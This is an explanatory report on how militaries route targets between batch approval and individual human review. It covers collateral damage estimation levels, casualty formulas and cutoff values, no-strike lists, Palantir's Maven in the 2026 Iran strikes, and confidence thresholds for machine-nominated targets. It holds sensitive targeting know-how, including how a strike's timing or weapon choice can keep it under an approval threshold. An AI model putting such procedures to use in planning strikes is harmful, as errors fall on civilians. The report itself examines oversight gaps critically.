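# Batch Approval of Low-Risk Military Targets and Individual Review of the Rest

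## What batch approval and individual review of targets are

Before a military attacks a target, an analyst or a machine has to nominate it and someone with authority has to approve it. In individual review, a person examines one nomination and has the power to refuse it. In batch approval, one decision authorises attack on a whole list or class of targets, without a separate look at each. A hybrid uses batch approval for targets that seem low-risk and individual review for those that are near civilians or a protected site such as a hospital, or that were identified with low confidence. The criteria and thresholds that determine which process a nomination goes through are called the routing rule.

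The subject matters more now that software can nominate targets faster than a staff can examine them. Some people defend sorting targets into batch approval and individual review as a sensible use of scarce human judgment. Others hold that every target needs its own judgment. Still others argue that whoever writes the routing rule has already made a targeting decision, which someone should review as one. These disagreements are about particular steps in the process, so this section describes the process first.

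### From nomination to attack

The US procedure is unusually open to inspection, partly because the American Civil Liberties Union has put online a 2009 Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*. The briefing is old, and current instructions may differ in detail.

In an invented example, a warehouse is nominated as a target because an analyst believes the enemy keeps missile launchers there. The analyst may have found it unaided or confirmed a label that image-recognition software put on a satellite picture. Staff first check that the file is complete. Intelligence agencies then vet the nomination. They examine the warehouse's identification, location and function, and any civilian objects of concern, and they vote and advise on the target. The next step is validation, a check that striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives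 and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used). If it passes, the warehouse goes on a target list.

The written procedure handles targets one at a time until they reach the list, where a single signature can cover many. Planners choose a weapon for the warehouse and run a collateral damage estimation, the standard five-level procedure for predicting harm to civilians. The commander then decides on strikes and refers any that exceed his authority to his superiors. The Joint Staff does not specify whether the commander weighs each entry or signs the list as a whole, and either would fit the procedure.

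Rules of engagement also let one decision cover many targets, though less visibly. In US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the 2009 rules assigned the authority to approve strikes according to the collateral damage estimate and the type of target. Somebody senior had therefore decided in advance who could approve strikes on whole classes of target, but a commander still had to approve each strike.

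The last check is positive identification, which means establishing that what is about to be struck is the intended, lawful target. The Joint Staff's standard is "reasonable certainty", and the duty falls on commanders, observers, weapons operators and analysts alike. A pilot over the warehouse looks at one target at a time, but mostly to check whether it is the building on the list, since deciding whether it belongs there is the job of people earlier in the process. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no pilot, so the identification has to be complete before launch.

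All this describes planned targeting, which can take days or months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, such as a launcher that drives out of the warehouse and parks under some trees. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the Central Command version of 2009, the unit that wanted the strike contacted a targeting cell, analysts estimated the collateral damage and consulted the intelligence agencies if necessary, and a commander heard the case and approved or refused it. This is individual review, but it has to be finished in the minutes before the launcher moves again. Batch approval is possible in dynamic targeting only if it is given beforehand, as a standing permission to strike, for example, any launcher of a certain type in a certain area with no civilians close by.

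Commanders have the authority to approve targets, and lawyers and analysts advise them. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, for the rule that commanders have the final say on targets and acceptable risk. Some decisions go to a higher authority. In 2009, "sensitive" targets, normally those with the highest casualty estimates, needed approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. Escalation means sending a nomination to a higher authority in this way, or taking it out of a batch and sending it to an individual reviewer.

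### The hybrid scheme and its three triggers

In the hybrid scheme, a commander approves a class of targets in advance, such as air-defence radars, launchers and military stores in one sector. Staff or software then check every nomination in the class against three triggers, any one of which is enough to require individual review.

- **Civilians nearby.** The estimate of people within reach of the weapon exceeds a set number, which may be zero.
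- **A protected site nearby.** The target lies within a set distance of an entry on the no-strike list, the register of places that may not be attacked unless their status changes. The 2009 categories ran from hospitals, schools and places of worship to housing, markets and waterworks, and they included any facility whose function is unknown.
- **A low-confidence identification.** The score that the software attaches to its own label ("mobile launcher, 0.71") falls below a threshold.

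Whatever trips none of the three stays in the batch tier and goes forward on the commander's original approval.

Here is an invented list of ten nominations. The routing rule escalates any nomination with a civilian recorded within 200 metres, a no-strike entry within 300 metres, or a confidence score under 0.90.

| No. | Nomination | Civilians within 200 m | Nearest no-strike entry | Confidence | Result |
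|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radar on a hilltop | 0 | 4 km | 0.97 | Batch |
| 2 | Launcher in a dry riverbed | 0 | 11 km | 0.94 | Batch |
| 3 | Bunker in an ammunition depot | 0 | 2.5 km | 0.98 | Batch |
| 4 | Command post in an office block | 30 | 900 m | 0.95 | Escalated: civilians |
| 5 | Launcher under a road bridge | 0 | 6 km | 0.71 | Escalated: confidence |
| 6 | Radio mast beside a shrine | 0 | 120 m | 0.96 | Escalated: protected site |
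| 7 | Drone workshop in a row of garages | 12 | 250 m | 0.83 | Escalated: all three |
| 8 | Fuel trucks in a lay-by | 0 | 5 km | 0.88 | Escalated: confidence |
| 9 | Coastal radar | 0 | 3 km | 0.93 | Batch |
| 10 | Storehouse on the edge of a barracks | 0 | 1.8 km | 0.96 | Batch |

Five of the ten targets go to a person for individual review. The reviewer of number 4 might ask for a smaller weapon or a strike at night, when the offices are empty. The reviewer of number 5 would probably ask for another look from a different sensor, since the "launcher" may be a lorry carrying pipes. The reviewer of number 7 may refuse the strike outright.

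The result depends heavily on the numbers in the rule, even when nothing on the ground has changed. With a confidence threshold of 0.85, the fuel trucks join the batch and nobody looks at them again. With a threshold of 0.95, the riverbed launcher and the coastal radar leave the batch, and the reviewers have seven targets to check instead of five.

Now suppose that the storehouse, number 10, became a school three years ago, but the no-strike list has no entry for it and the population data still show an empty military building. The software correctly matches the building to the one in the file, no trigger fires, and the school stays in the batch tier. This is a missed escalation: a nomination left in the batch that should have gone to individual review. The triggers test a nomination against what the databases hold, so a gap in the databases can make a target look safer than it is. This is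 a current concern after the American strike on a girls' school at Minab, in Iran, on 28 February 2026, which reportedly resulted from out-of-date intelligence.

### Systems that recommend and weapons that select

Batch approval differs from the use of autonomous weapons, though the two are easy to confuse. Sari (2026) cites the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" on its own after someone has switched it on. Sari's example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, which searches, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement. A decision support system only sorts intelligence or recommends targets, and people decide what to do next. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates should keep such systems separate, because a criticism of one kind often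 does not apply to another. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar distinction in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

The hybrid scheme falls on the decision-support side of that line, but how clearly depends on what the commander approved. If he approved a closed list of 200 items, he could have read any of them before signing. Approving an open class lets software later add nominations that no approver has seen. A person may still launch the weapon, but the software and the routing rule then determine which object in the sector is targeted, which is uncomfortably close to the directive's word "select".

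### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the American software company Palantir, has made this issue pressing. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives one of the fuller public descriptions. The platform puts intelligence feeds (179 in Central Command's version in 2024) on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people validate the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks one detected target, compares available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect.

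According to CSIS, a US Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 had about 20 people in its targeting cell and matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven in a sworn statement with enabling attacks on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That count excludes a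 further round of strikes in July, which CENTCOM's *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026) announces.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, gives a slightly higher figure, writing that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, and links the number to a Reuters report of 20 March. That report, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), mentions only "thousands of targeted strikes" over three weeks and does not give Maven's share of them. The figure also seems too high for that date. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the United States and Israel had together struck over 15,000 targets by day 14, apparently more than half of them Israeli, and the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. That would put the American total on 20 March at roughly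 11,000 or less. Neither the 13,500 nor the "almost all" has a traceable source, so the official count of 13,000 is safer. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley says that Epic Fury "leveraged" Maven to conduct its strike missions, which ties the system to the campaign as a whole but does not establish that it nominated each target.

Reviewing 1,000 targets individually in a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours of work, or seven desks staffed around the clock. In eight-hour shifts that is 21 people, roughly the whole of the slimmed-down cell or one per cent of the old one. At an hour per target, it would take 42 desks. The shortage of reviewers therefore depends partly on how many people a military chooses to employ. Reviewers also did not have to examine all the first day's targets on that day. CSIS thinks the pace later dropped partly because the original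 list ran out and new targets take time to identify, validate and develop. Much of the opening list must therefore have existed before the war, which left time to review it.

In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, meaning a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, the number of targets awaiting human review will keep growing.

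### What is public and what is inference

Public sources document several parts of the hybrid scheme. The Joint Staff's briefing covers the no-strike list, permissions that vary with target type and expected harm, and escalation to higher authority. CSIS documents people checking machine-made labels. Software that looks for civilians in or beside proposed targets exists at least as a concept. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Palantir engineers demonstrated the concept at a Washington exhibition.

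Public descriptions of Maven don't mention a commander approving a whole class of machine-nominated targets at once, or a confidence score below which a person must review a nomination. The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets were reviewed individually, or how long those reviews took. The pace in Iran suggests that American forces used batch approval, but the prepared target list weakens that inference. Israel's official position, as set out in *JUSTICE*, a magazine for Jewish lawyers, is that AI serves only the early, intelligence-gathering stage and that people, including legal advisers, check what follows. Press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended individuals as targets, describe something much closer to batch approval.

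Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. This statement is true under both individual review and batch approval, because a commander who signs a list of 400 targets after reading the first page has made the final decision on all of them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

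When one signature approves a whole class of targets, most of the judgment about each target has already been made by whoever set the routing rule's criteria (the 200 metres, the 0.90 and the date of the no-strike list). It therefore matters who decided what counts as low-risk and who checked that decision.

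## How collateral damage estimation sorts targets into tiers

The American military was sorting targets by expected harm a decade before Project Maven began. It uses collateral damage estimation (CDE) to determine who must approve a strike. An analyst identifies the civilians near a target, looks for a weapon that would spare them and, if none would, estimates how many people the strike will kill or injure. Depending on the result, the commander planning the strike makes the decision or refers it to a higher authority, sometimes the President.

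The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) is the fullest public account of the method. The Joint Chiefs did not approve it for public release at the time, but the Pentagon has since released it. The first edition combined two 2007 directives (a manual on estimating damage and a policy on places that forces may not strike), both of which the Department of Defense cancelled.

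The current edition, 3160.01E, dates from 31 July 2024 and is open only to readers with military or government access. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) gives some idea of its contents. Students still learn five levels under the same names, fill in a casualty worksheet and look up weapon radii in tables. The only substantive change on the public record is that the Joint Chiefs removed the casualty cutoff value from edition C. This value was the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. The figures that follow are from 2015, and the radii, percentages and exclusions may also have changed since then.

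### The five questions

The method rests on five questions, which somebody has to answer before any attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Is there anything within range of the weapon's effects that needs protecting, such as civilians, civilian buildings, people the enemy is using as human shields, or chemicals that could spread?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
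4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The fifth question combines two tasks. The first is to decide whether the expected harm is excessive. The law of war requires this proportionality judgment, which depends on the target's value and so cannot be read from a table. The second is to decide whether a higher commander must approve the strike. In 2015, this largely meant comparing the number of expected deaths with a limit in the rules of engagement. Only this comparison works as a routing rule. A strike can fall within the limit and still be unlawful, because two expected deaths may be excessive for a target of trivial value.

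The Joint Chiefs reworded the first question in 2015 to make clear that identification is not mainly the CDE analyst's job. The analyst confirms that somebody has identified the target and stops if nobody has.

### How the levels work

At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians or civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the result is "low", the analysis ends, and the method supports a strike under that level's restrictions. If there are any, the result is "high", which at this stage means only that the analyst must go on to the next level. At that level, tighter restrictions on the weapon reduce the hazard area.

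The size of the area depends on a radius for each weapon, which accounts for how far the blast and fragments reach and how far off target the weapon might land. This error has two parts. One is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons land, and the other is the distance within which the target's true position lies 90 percent of the time. Weapons experts combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the distances were 6 and 8 metres, the total error would be 10 metres.

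The real radii are in restricted tables, so this example uses invented ones to show how an analyst might assess a strike on a warehouse with a house 60 metres from the aimpoint.

| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Invented radius | Result | What a "low" would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 900 m | High | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Any guided weapon | 400 m | High | Guided weapons only |
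| 3 | One guided warhead that explodes inside the target or underground | 110 m | High | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, with a delayed fuse |
| 4 | The same warhead, assessed against that type of house | 45 m | Low | The same as level 3 |

The strike is rated "CDE 4 low", and the pilot may use only that warhead (or one with a smaller radius) and that fuse setting. If the house were 40 metres away, the analyst would have to proceed to level 5 and estimate casualties.

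At level 1, besides drawing a circle around the target, the analyst checks whether the rules of engagement allow the strike, whether civilians use the target, and whether hitting it could release poison, start an uncontrollable fire or cause a flood. At level 3 the choice of fuse matters a great deal, because a warhead that explodes underground or inside a building loses most of its fragments to the earth or the walls, leaving flying debris as the main danger outside. At level 4 the analyst also considers how nearby buildings are constructed, since some resist blast better than others. The analyst assumes at this level that civilians are indoors, so a target with an outdoor site such as a park within its level 3 hazard area goes to level 5.

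Two thresholds set the edge of the hazard area. At levels 1 to 3, a person just outside it must have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs assume this person is standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the threshold is less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast. The instruction defines this figure inconsistently, as an amount of damage in its overview and as a probability of damage in an appendix. People remain the main concern at level 4, and the reasoning is that those indoors are hurt mostly when a structure collapses or sends debris flying. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that debris thrown by the blast has been a significant hazard in operations and that nobody has characterised its effects.

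People can therefore still be hurt when the result is "low". Suppose ten people stand in a field just beyond the line at level 3, each with a 9 percent chance of a serious wound. On average 0.9 would be seriously wounded, yet the result would be "low" and no one would estimate casualties. The actual risk at the line is probably smaller in most cases, since the radii are based on the least accurate guidance system and rounded up. Still, the Joint Chiefs do not apply the method to live-fire training, because it allows more risk than they would tolerate there.

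The rating also applies to a specific combination of target, weapon and circumstances. A warehouse rated "low" for a small warhead that explodes underground may be "high" for a larger one, and the Joint Chiefs call the estimates perishable because the surroundings change. Someone who approves a batch of low-rated targets is therefore relying on each strike being carried out with the weapon and fuse assumed in its estimate.

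Each further level of analysis restricts the choice of weapon or how a crew may deliver it, which can make the strike less likely to work or more dangerous for the crew. This is a reason to stop at the first level that gives a "low" estimate, even when a more refined analysis might further reduce the risk to civilians.

A person makes each of these estimates. Analysts train for five days and must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, according to the Joint Targeting School. Central Command told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that its analysts must enter data into the software directly. So a person has given some attention to every target rated "low", which the hybrid scheme doesn't guarantee for its batch tier. But this is not full individual review, because the analyst estimates damage and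 has no authority to refuse the strike.

### Level 5: counting casualties

Level 5 is the only level that can end in "high", because at the earlier levels the analyst can still try a more refined analysis. At level 5 the analyst can't shrink the circles any further, so they estimate the casualties and compare them with the cutoff value. Some targets, including those that civilians also use, go to level 5 regardless of the distances.

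For each place within the hazard area, the formula is:

*Expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

For example, a one-story brick market hall near a target, 50 feet long and 30 feet wide, covers 1,500 square feet. If a quarter of that lies within the weapon's radius, the affected area is 375 square feet. At 8 people per 1,000 square feet, there are 3 people in that area.

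The casualty factor is in effect the share of those people the analyst expects to become casualties, and it can be only 0.25 or 1.0. It is 0.25 for people in a building that reaches only into the outer half of the radius, and 1.0 for people who are outdoors or in a building with any part in the inner half. The brick hall lies in the outer half, so its estimate is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 expected casualties.

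Now put the same market under canvas. The method treats canvas tents as outdoor places, so the factor becomes 1.0 and the estimate 3. (The radius for outdoor places is normally larger as well, but the example keeps the affected share at a quarter to isolate the factor.)

The analyst adds up the estimates for all affected places and rounds the total up to a whole number. The brick hall's 0.75 becomes 1, which does not exceed the cutoff of 1, so the strike is "CDE 5 low" and stays within the commander's authority. The tent's 3 exceeds the cutoff, so the strike is "CDE 5 high" and needs higher approval. The number of people and the cutoff are the same in both cases, so the approval level differs only because of the casualty factor.

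Other inputs can have the same effect. At 11 people per 1,000 square feet instead of 8, the estimate for the brick hall is 1.03, which rounds up to 2 and exceeds the cutoff. Regional commands fill in the density tables for different kinds of building, but analysts should use better local information when they have it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX on protecting civilians, told Defense Daily that he and his colleagues had used old census figures, which biased the results. Rounding up is cautious, and with a cutoff of zero, even an estimate of 0.05 goes to a higher authority.

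The commander can also stay under the cutoff by choosing when to strike. The analyst makes separate estimates for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If the canvas market is empty after dark, its night estimate is zero, and the strike becomes "CDE 5 low" with the restriction "night attack only". The final result is "high" only if every estimate exceeds the cutoff.

A "CDE 5 high" target goes to the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process, or STAR. The Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless orders have delegated that authority to someone lower down. STAR also covers strikes that could have serious political consequences, spread effects across a border or cause environmental damage, even when the casualty estimate is low. It corresponds to escalation to higher command in the hybrid scheme.

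### The no-strike list, dual-use sites and old imagery

Answering the second of the five questions requires knowing what stands near the target. Much of that knowledge comes from the no-strike list, which has two categories. Category I holds the most sensitive places, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and dams. Category II holds less sensitive ones, such as housing, markets and public utilities.

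Staff can start a list by searching the military's intelligence database for the codes that mark each kind of facility. The Joint Chiefs call the result "rudimentary" and expect regional commands to add to and correct it. When staff update the list, they may review only additions and deletions, on the grounds that someone has already verified the older entries. This saves work, but staff may miss a building whose use has changed since the last check.

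The coverage is probably uneven as well. Intelligence staff prioritize the areas around listed targets or designated search areas. If they have neither, they start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, progressively smaller cities, and finally places with 20,000 people or fewer.

Some rules guard against these gaps. Analysts must search imagery for civilian buildings missing from the list, and they may not ignore a building because it is small unless it is clearly uninhabitable. Commands may add a site at risk to the list before anyone has verified it. A school or clinic inside a military base counts as civilian unless somebody confirms otherwise. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack.

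A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Normally the regional commander or a deputy must remove it from the no-strike list before forces can strike it. Forces may skip that step if they are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent.

Dual-use sites serve both soldiers and civilians, as some power stations and telephone exchanges do. They always require a level 5 estimate. The analyst counts everyone in the affected part of the site as a civilian, unless intelligence shows otherwise, and applies a casualty factor of 1.0. These rules are stricter than those for a neighbouring house, but the strike can still be rated "low" if the estimate does not exceed the cutoff.

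Imagery for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence gives no sign that civilian buildings in the area have changed. If the analyst has only older imagery, he must tell the commander about the additional risk, but the strike can go ahead. The limit does not require anyone to update the underlying database every 90 days. Even recent imagery may not show that a building's use has changed, since a converted warehouse may look much the same from above.

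For urgent strikes, an air controller on the ground, a forward observer or an aircrew makes a cruder field estimate, typically as a spoken judgment. The Joint Chiefs call this "a degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want at least one certified CDE analyst in the approval chain and do not normally allow level 4 analysis in the field. So the roughest estimates tend to go to targets that turn up unexpectedly, which may be the ones the military knows least about.

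### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs are frank about what the estimate doesn't include:

- passers-by, such as pedestrians and people in cars, whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty
- secondary explosions, when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel at the target
- weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors and changes that the operator makes to the attack
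- the full effect of terrain, since weapons can have a much wider reach over flat open ground than the tables allow

Any of these can cause a strike with a low estimate to kill civilians. In west Mosul in 2017, for example, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Some weapons need no estimate, including tank guns and aircraft cannon of up to 105 millimetres, but the commander must still apply the law of war.

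The most important omission is that CDE does not estimate how likely it is that the target has been misidentified. It begins after somebody has identified the target, and it assumes they were right. In a footnote to the first question, the Joint Chiefs remark that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They give no figures, and the remark is now over a decade old, but they are the body responsible for the method.

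A mistake in identifying the target also distorts the casualty estimate. CDE counts civilians inside the target only if the target is dual-use or the analyst knows of human shields there. In the invented example of the storehouse that became a school, if nothing else stands nearby, the analyst can follow every step correctly and rate the building "CDE 1 low" without anyone estimating the number of children inside. CDE can therefore supply the hybrid scheme's triggers for nearby civilians and protected sites, but the scheme needs another way to test whether the target was identified correctly.

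### The cutoff value and its removal

Adams (2017), a US Army major writing on targeting law, defines the casualty cutoff value as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties in a strike that falls within a decision maker's authority. Somebody more senior decides on strikes above that number and may still approve them. The commander must still refuse a strike below it if the harm would be excessive. People easily misread the value as the number of civilians a commander is allowed to kill, and some journalists and human rights organisations went further and called it a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the charge because of what the International Criminal Court's statute requires prosecutors to prove about a commander's state of mind.

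Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who ran drone operations at the start of the war in Afghanistan, told Defense Daily how the cutoff originated. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in Kandahar. The American air commander wanted to fire, but a lawyer at Central Command in Florida objected that four people near Omar might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could go ahead without an argument. This is the recollection of one participant who plainly resents the lawyers. If it is accurate, the cutoff began as a way to speed up approval, much as batch approval does, and only later became known as a restraint.

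The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", but he offered no data. The military had not systematically checked its estimates against the results of strikes, so it probably could not have measured whether the cutoffs worked.

Gersten objected that a fixed number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make these judgments. David Deptula, a retired air force general, criticised the limit of zero that applied for long periods in the war against Islamic State. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. That is a serious argument against a very low cutoff, but it does not show that there should be no cutoff, because raising the number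 would also address his objection.

On the other side, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that a cutoff forces planners to discuss, before they enter a conflict, what civilian harm they will accept. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought it made commanders consider people they would otherwise see only from the air. He also said there was strong evidence that a lower cutoff leads to fewer civilian deaths. The article does not give that evidence, and a simple comparison between campaigns could not show that the cutoff was the cause, because commanders may adopt low limits when the fighting is less intense.

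Garlasco and Woods agree that the main weakness is that nobody knows how accurate the casualty estimates are, but they draw opposite conclusions. Garlasco sees little purpose in a cutoff based on a number nobody can trust. Woods said he might be more relaxed about losing the cutoff if the estimates were properly calibrated and commanders learned from their mistakes. Woods has the stronger argument. A cutoff that triggers a second look can be useful even when it is imprecise, because the senior officer can question the estimate as well as the strike. Garlasco's objection does apply to strikes that stay below the cutoff, since no senior officer reviews them even if the estimate is too low.

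It is unclear what sets the threshold now. Under the 2015 instruction, the rules of engagement and other orders from the President or the Secretary of Defense determined who could approve which strikes, and those orders could include the cutoff among other limits. If the orders didn't cover this, regional commanders could set their own limits. This arrangement probably remains in place without the cutoff, and the orders for a particular operation may still include a numerical limit. Students still calculate casualties at level 5 under the 2026 syllabus, but the public cannot know what commanders compare the total with.

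Garlasco said the cutoff had been replaced by civilian harm mitigation, by which he meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating strikes, making amends and learning from the results. This could do more for civilians than a single number, but it does not specify when a strike must go to a higher commander. The Pentagon issued a 52-page instruction on civilian harm mitigation in December 2023 (Military Times, 2023). In April 2025 officials told The Intercept (2025) that staff who did this work at regional commands would move to other roles. Central Command replied that its own team would continue "for the foreseeable future". Anyone designing a hybrid scheme today would have to choose a civilian-casualty trigger without a public American standard to copy.

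### The French version

French doctrine uses the same five levels but links them to the chain of command differently. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, describes the French method as fully compatible with the US and NATO methods. The Joint Targeting School lists the French national targeting centre at Creil among the schools that teach its course, so French and American analysts now learn from the same material.

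In the French system, each level has its own decision-making authority, and higher levels require a more senior one. If a strike fails a criterion at level 2, the officer who could have approved it at that level can no longer do so. The 2015 American instruction does not require a more senior authority at each level. A "low" at level 4 carries more restrictions on the weapon than a "low" at level 1, but the instruction itself requires higher approval because of casualties only when the level 5 estimate exceeds the cutoff. American rules of engagement can add further steps, as Central Command's did in 2009. The French doctrine does not mention a casualty cutoff value.

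In France, senior commanders on the Defence Staff also choose explicitly what probability of death or injury to accept, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and may choose differently for different theatres. That probability stays the same from level 1 to level 4, because tighter restrictions on the weapon make up for the shorter distance to civilians. In the American system, the 10 percent and 1 percent thresholds are built into the weapon tables, and a commander who sees only "CDE 3 low" may never think about them.

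Level 4 requires a more senior officer even though the risk is no greater than at level 1, probably because the risk stays that low only if the crew uses the right warhead, fuse and method of delivery, and more can go wrong when safety depends on all three. CICDE insists that the estimate identifies who may decide on a strike and does not itself authorise or forbid one. A French commander therefore has to involve someone more senior well before the expected casualties reach any particular number, which means more work for senior officers and probably more delay.

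## How a confidence threshold decides which identifications a person checks

Collateral damage estimation assumes the target has been identified correctly, so the hybrid scheme relies on its confidence threshold to send doubtful identifications to a person.

Computer scientists call this classification with a reject option. C. K. Chow described it for character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 he analysed how errors fall as the machine declines to label more cases. "Reject" means only that the machine gives no answer, so in targeting a "rejected" nomination goes to individual review, where a person may still approve it. More recent work calls much the same thing selective classification.

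*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines two measures of how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine answers without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the invented list of ten nominations, three had scores under 0.90, so coverage was 70 percent on the confidence trigger alone. Counting the queue is enough to calculate coverage, but measuring selective risk requires finding out the truth about cases that no reviewer looked at.

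Raising the threshold usually lowers both the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on those cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a model isn't much use in practice if it is very accurate only because it hardly ever answers, or if it answers everything and is often wrong. Somebody has to choose a threshold between these extremes.

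### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a label has probability *p* of being right, a wrong strike costs *L* and a review costs *c*. Suppose also that the reviewer always corrects a mistake. Accepting the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so escalation is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The cutoff is therefore 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the loss from a review and *L* is the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in the same form, with *L* set to 1. If *c* is a fifth of *L*, the cutoff is 0.8. The rule treats all probabilities above the cutoff the same, including 0.88 and 0.96.

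Anyone who picks a threshold implicitly decides how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one wrong strike, and the formula can be used in reverse to calculate that number.

| Threshold | Reviews equal to one wrong strike | Analyst time, at ten minutes a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 17 hours |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 167 hours |

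If a review takes up only an analyst's time, a threshold of 0.90 treats a strike on the wrong target as no worse than losing an hour and forty minutes of that time. Few people would openly defend that. But *c* can cover much more than time, because a launcher may drive off and fire during the review, and this could justify a lower threshold for launchers than for bunkers. Setting the threshold still requires a value judgment, even if an engineer enters the number, because test data cannot determine how to weigh the people the launcher might kill against the people a wrong strike might kill.

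Very high thresholds are also hard to verify. If a wrong strike is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the threshold is 0.9999. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 labels above that threshold is wrong, testers would need to check about 30,000 of them and find no errors. Few militaries have that many verified pictures of an enemy's missile launchers. A commander who puts a very high value on avoiding wrong strikes would therefore need a threshold that nobody can verify, and could act on that value only by having a person review every identification.

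*L* also varies from target to target. Mistaking one empty lorry for another matters less than mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) distinguishes a global reject option, which uses one threshold for everything, from a local one, which uses separate thresholds for different classes or kinds of input. The hybrid scheme's triggers for civilians and protected sites already partly serve the purpose of local thresholds.

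### Fallible and busy reviewers

The derivation assumed that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *r* of the errors, escalating a case is worthwhile when *r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, and the cutoff becomes 1 − *c*/(*rL*). If a wrong strike counts as much as 100 reviews and reviewers catch half the errors, the cutoff drops from 0.99 to 0.98. Less accurate reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, which makes sense if they would only be looking at the same unclear image, though it would be better to give them data from a second sensor.

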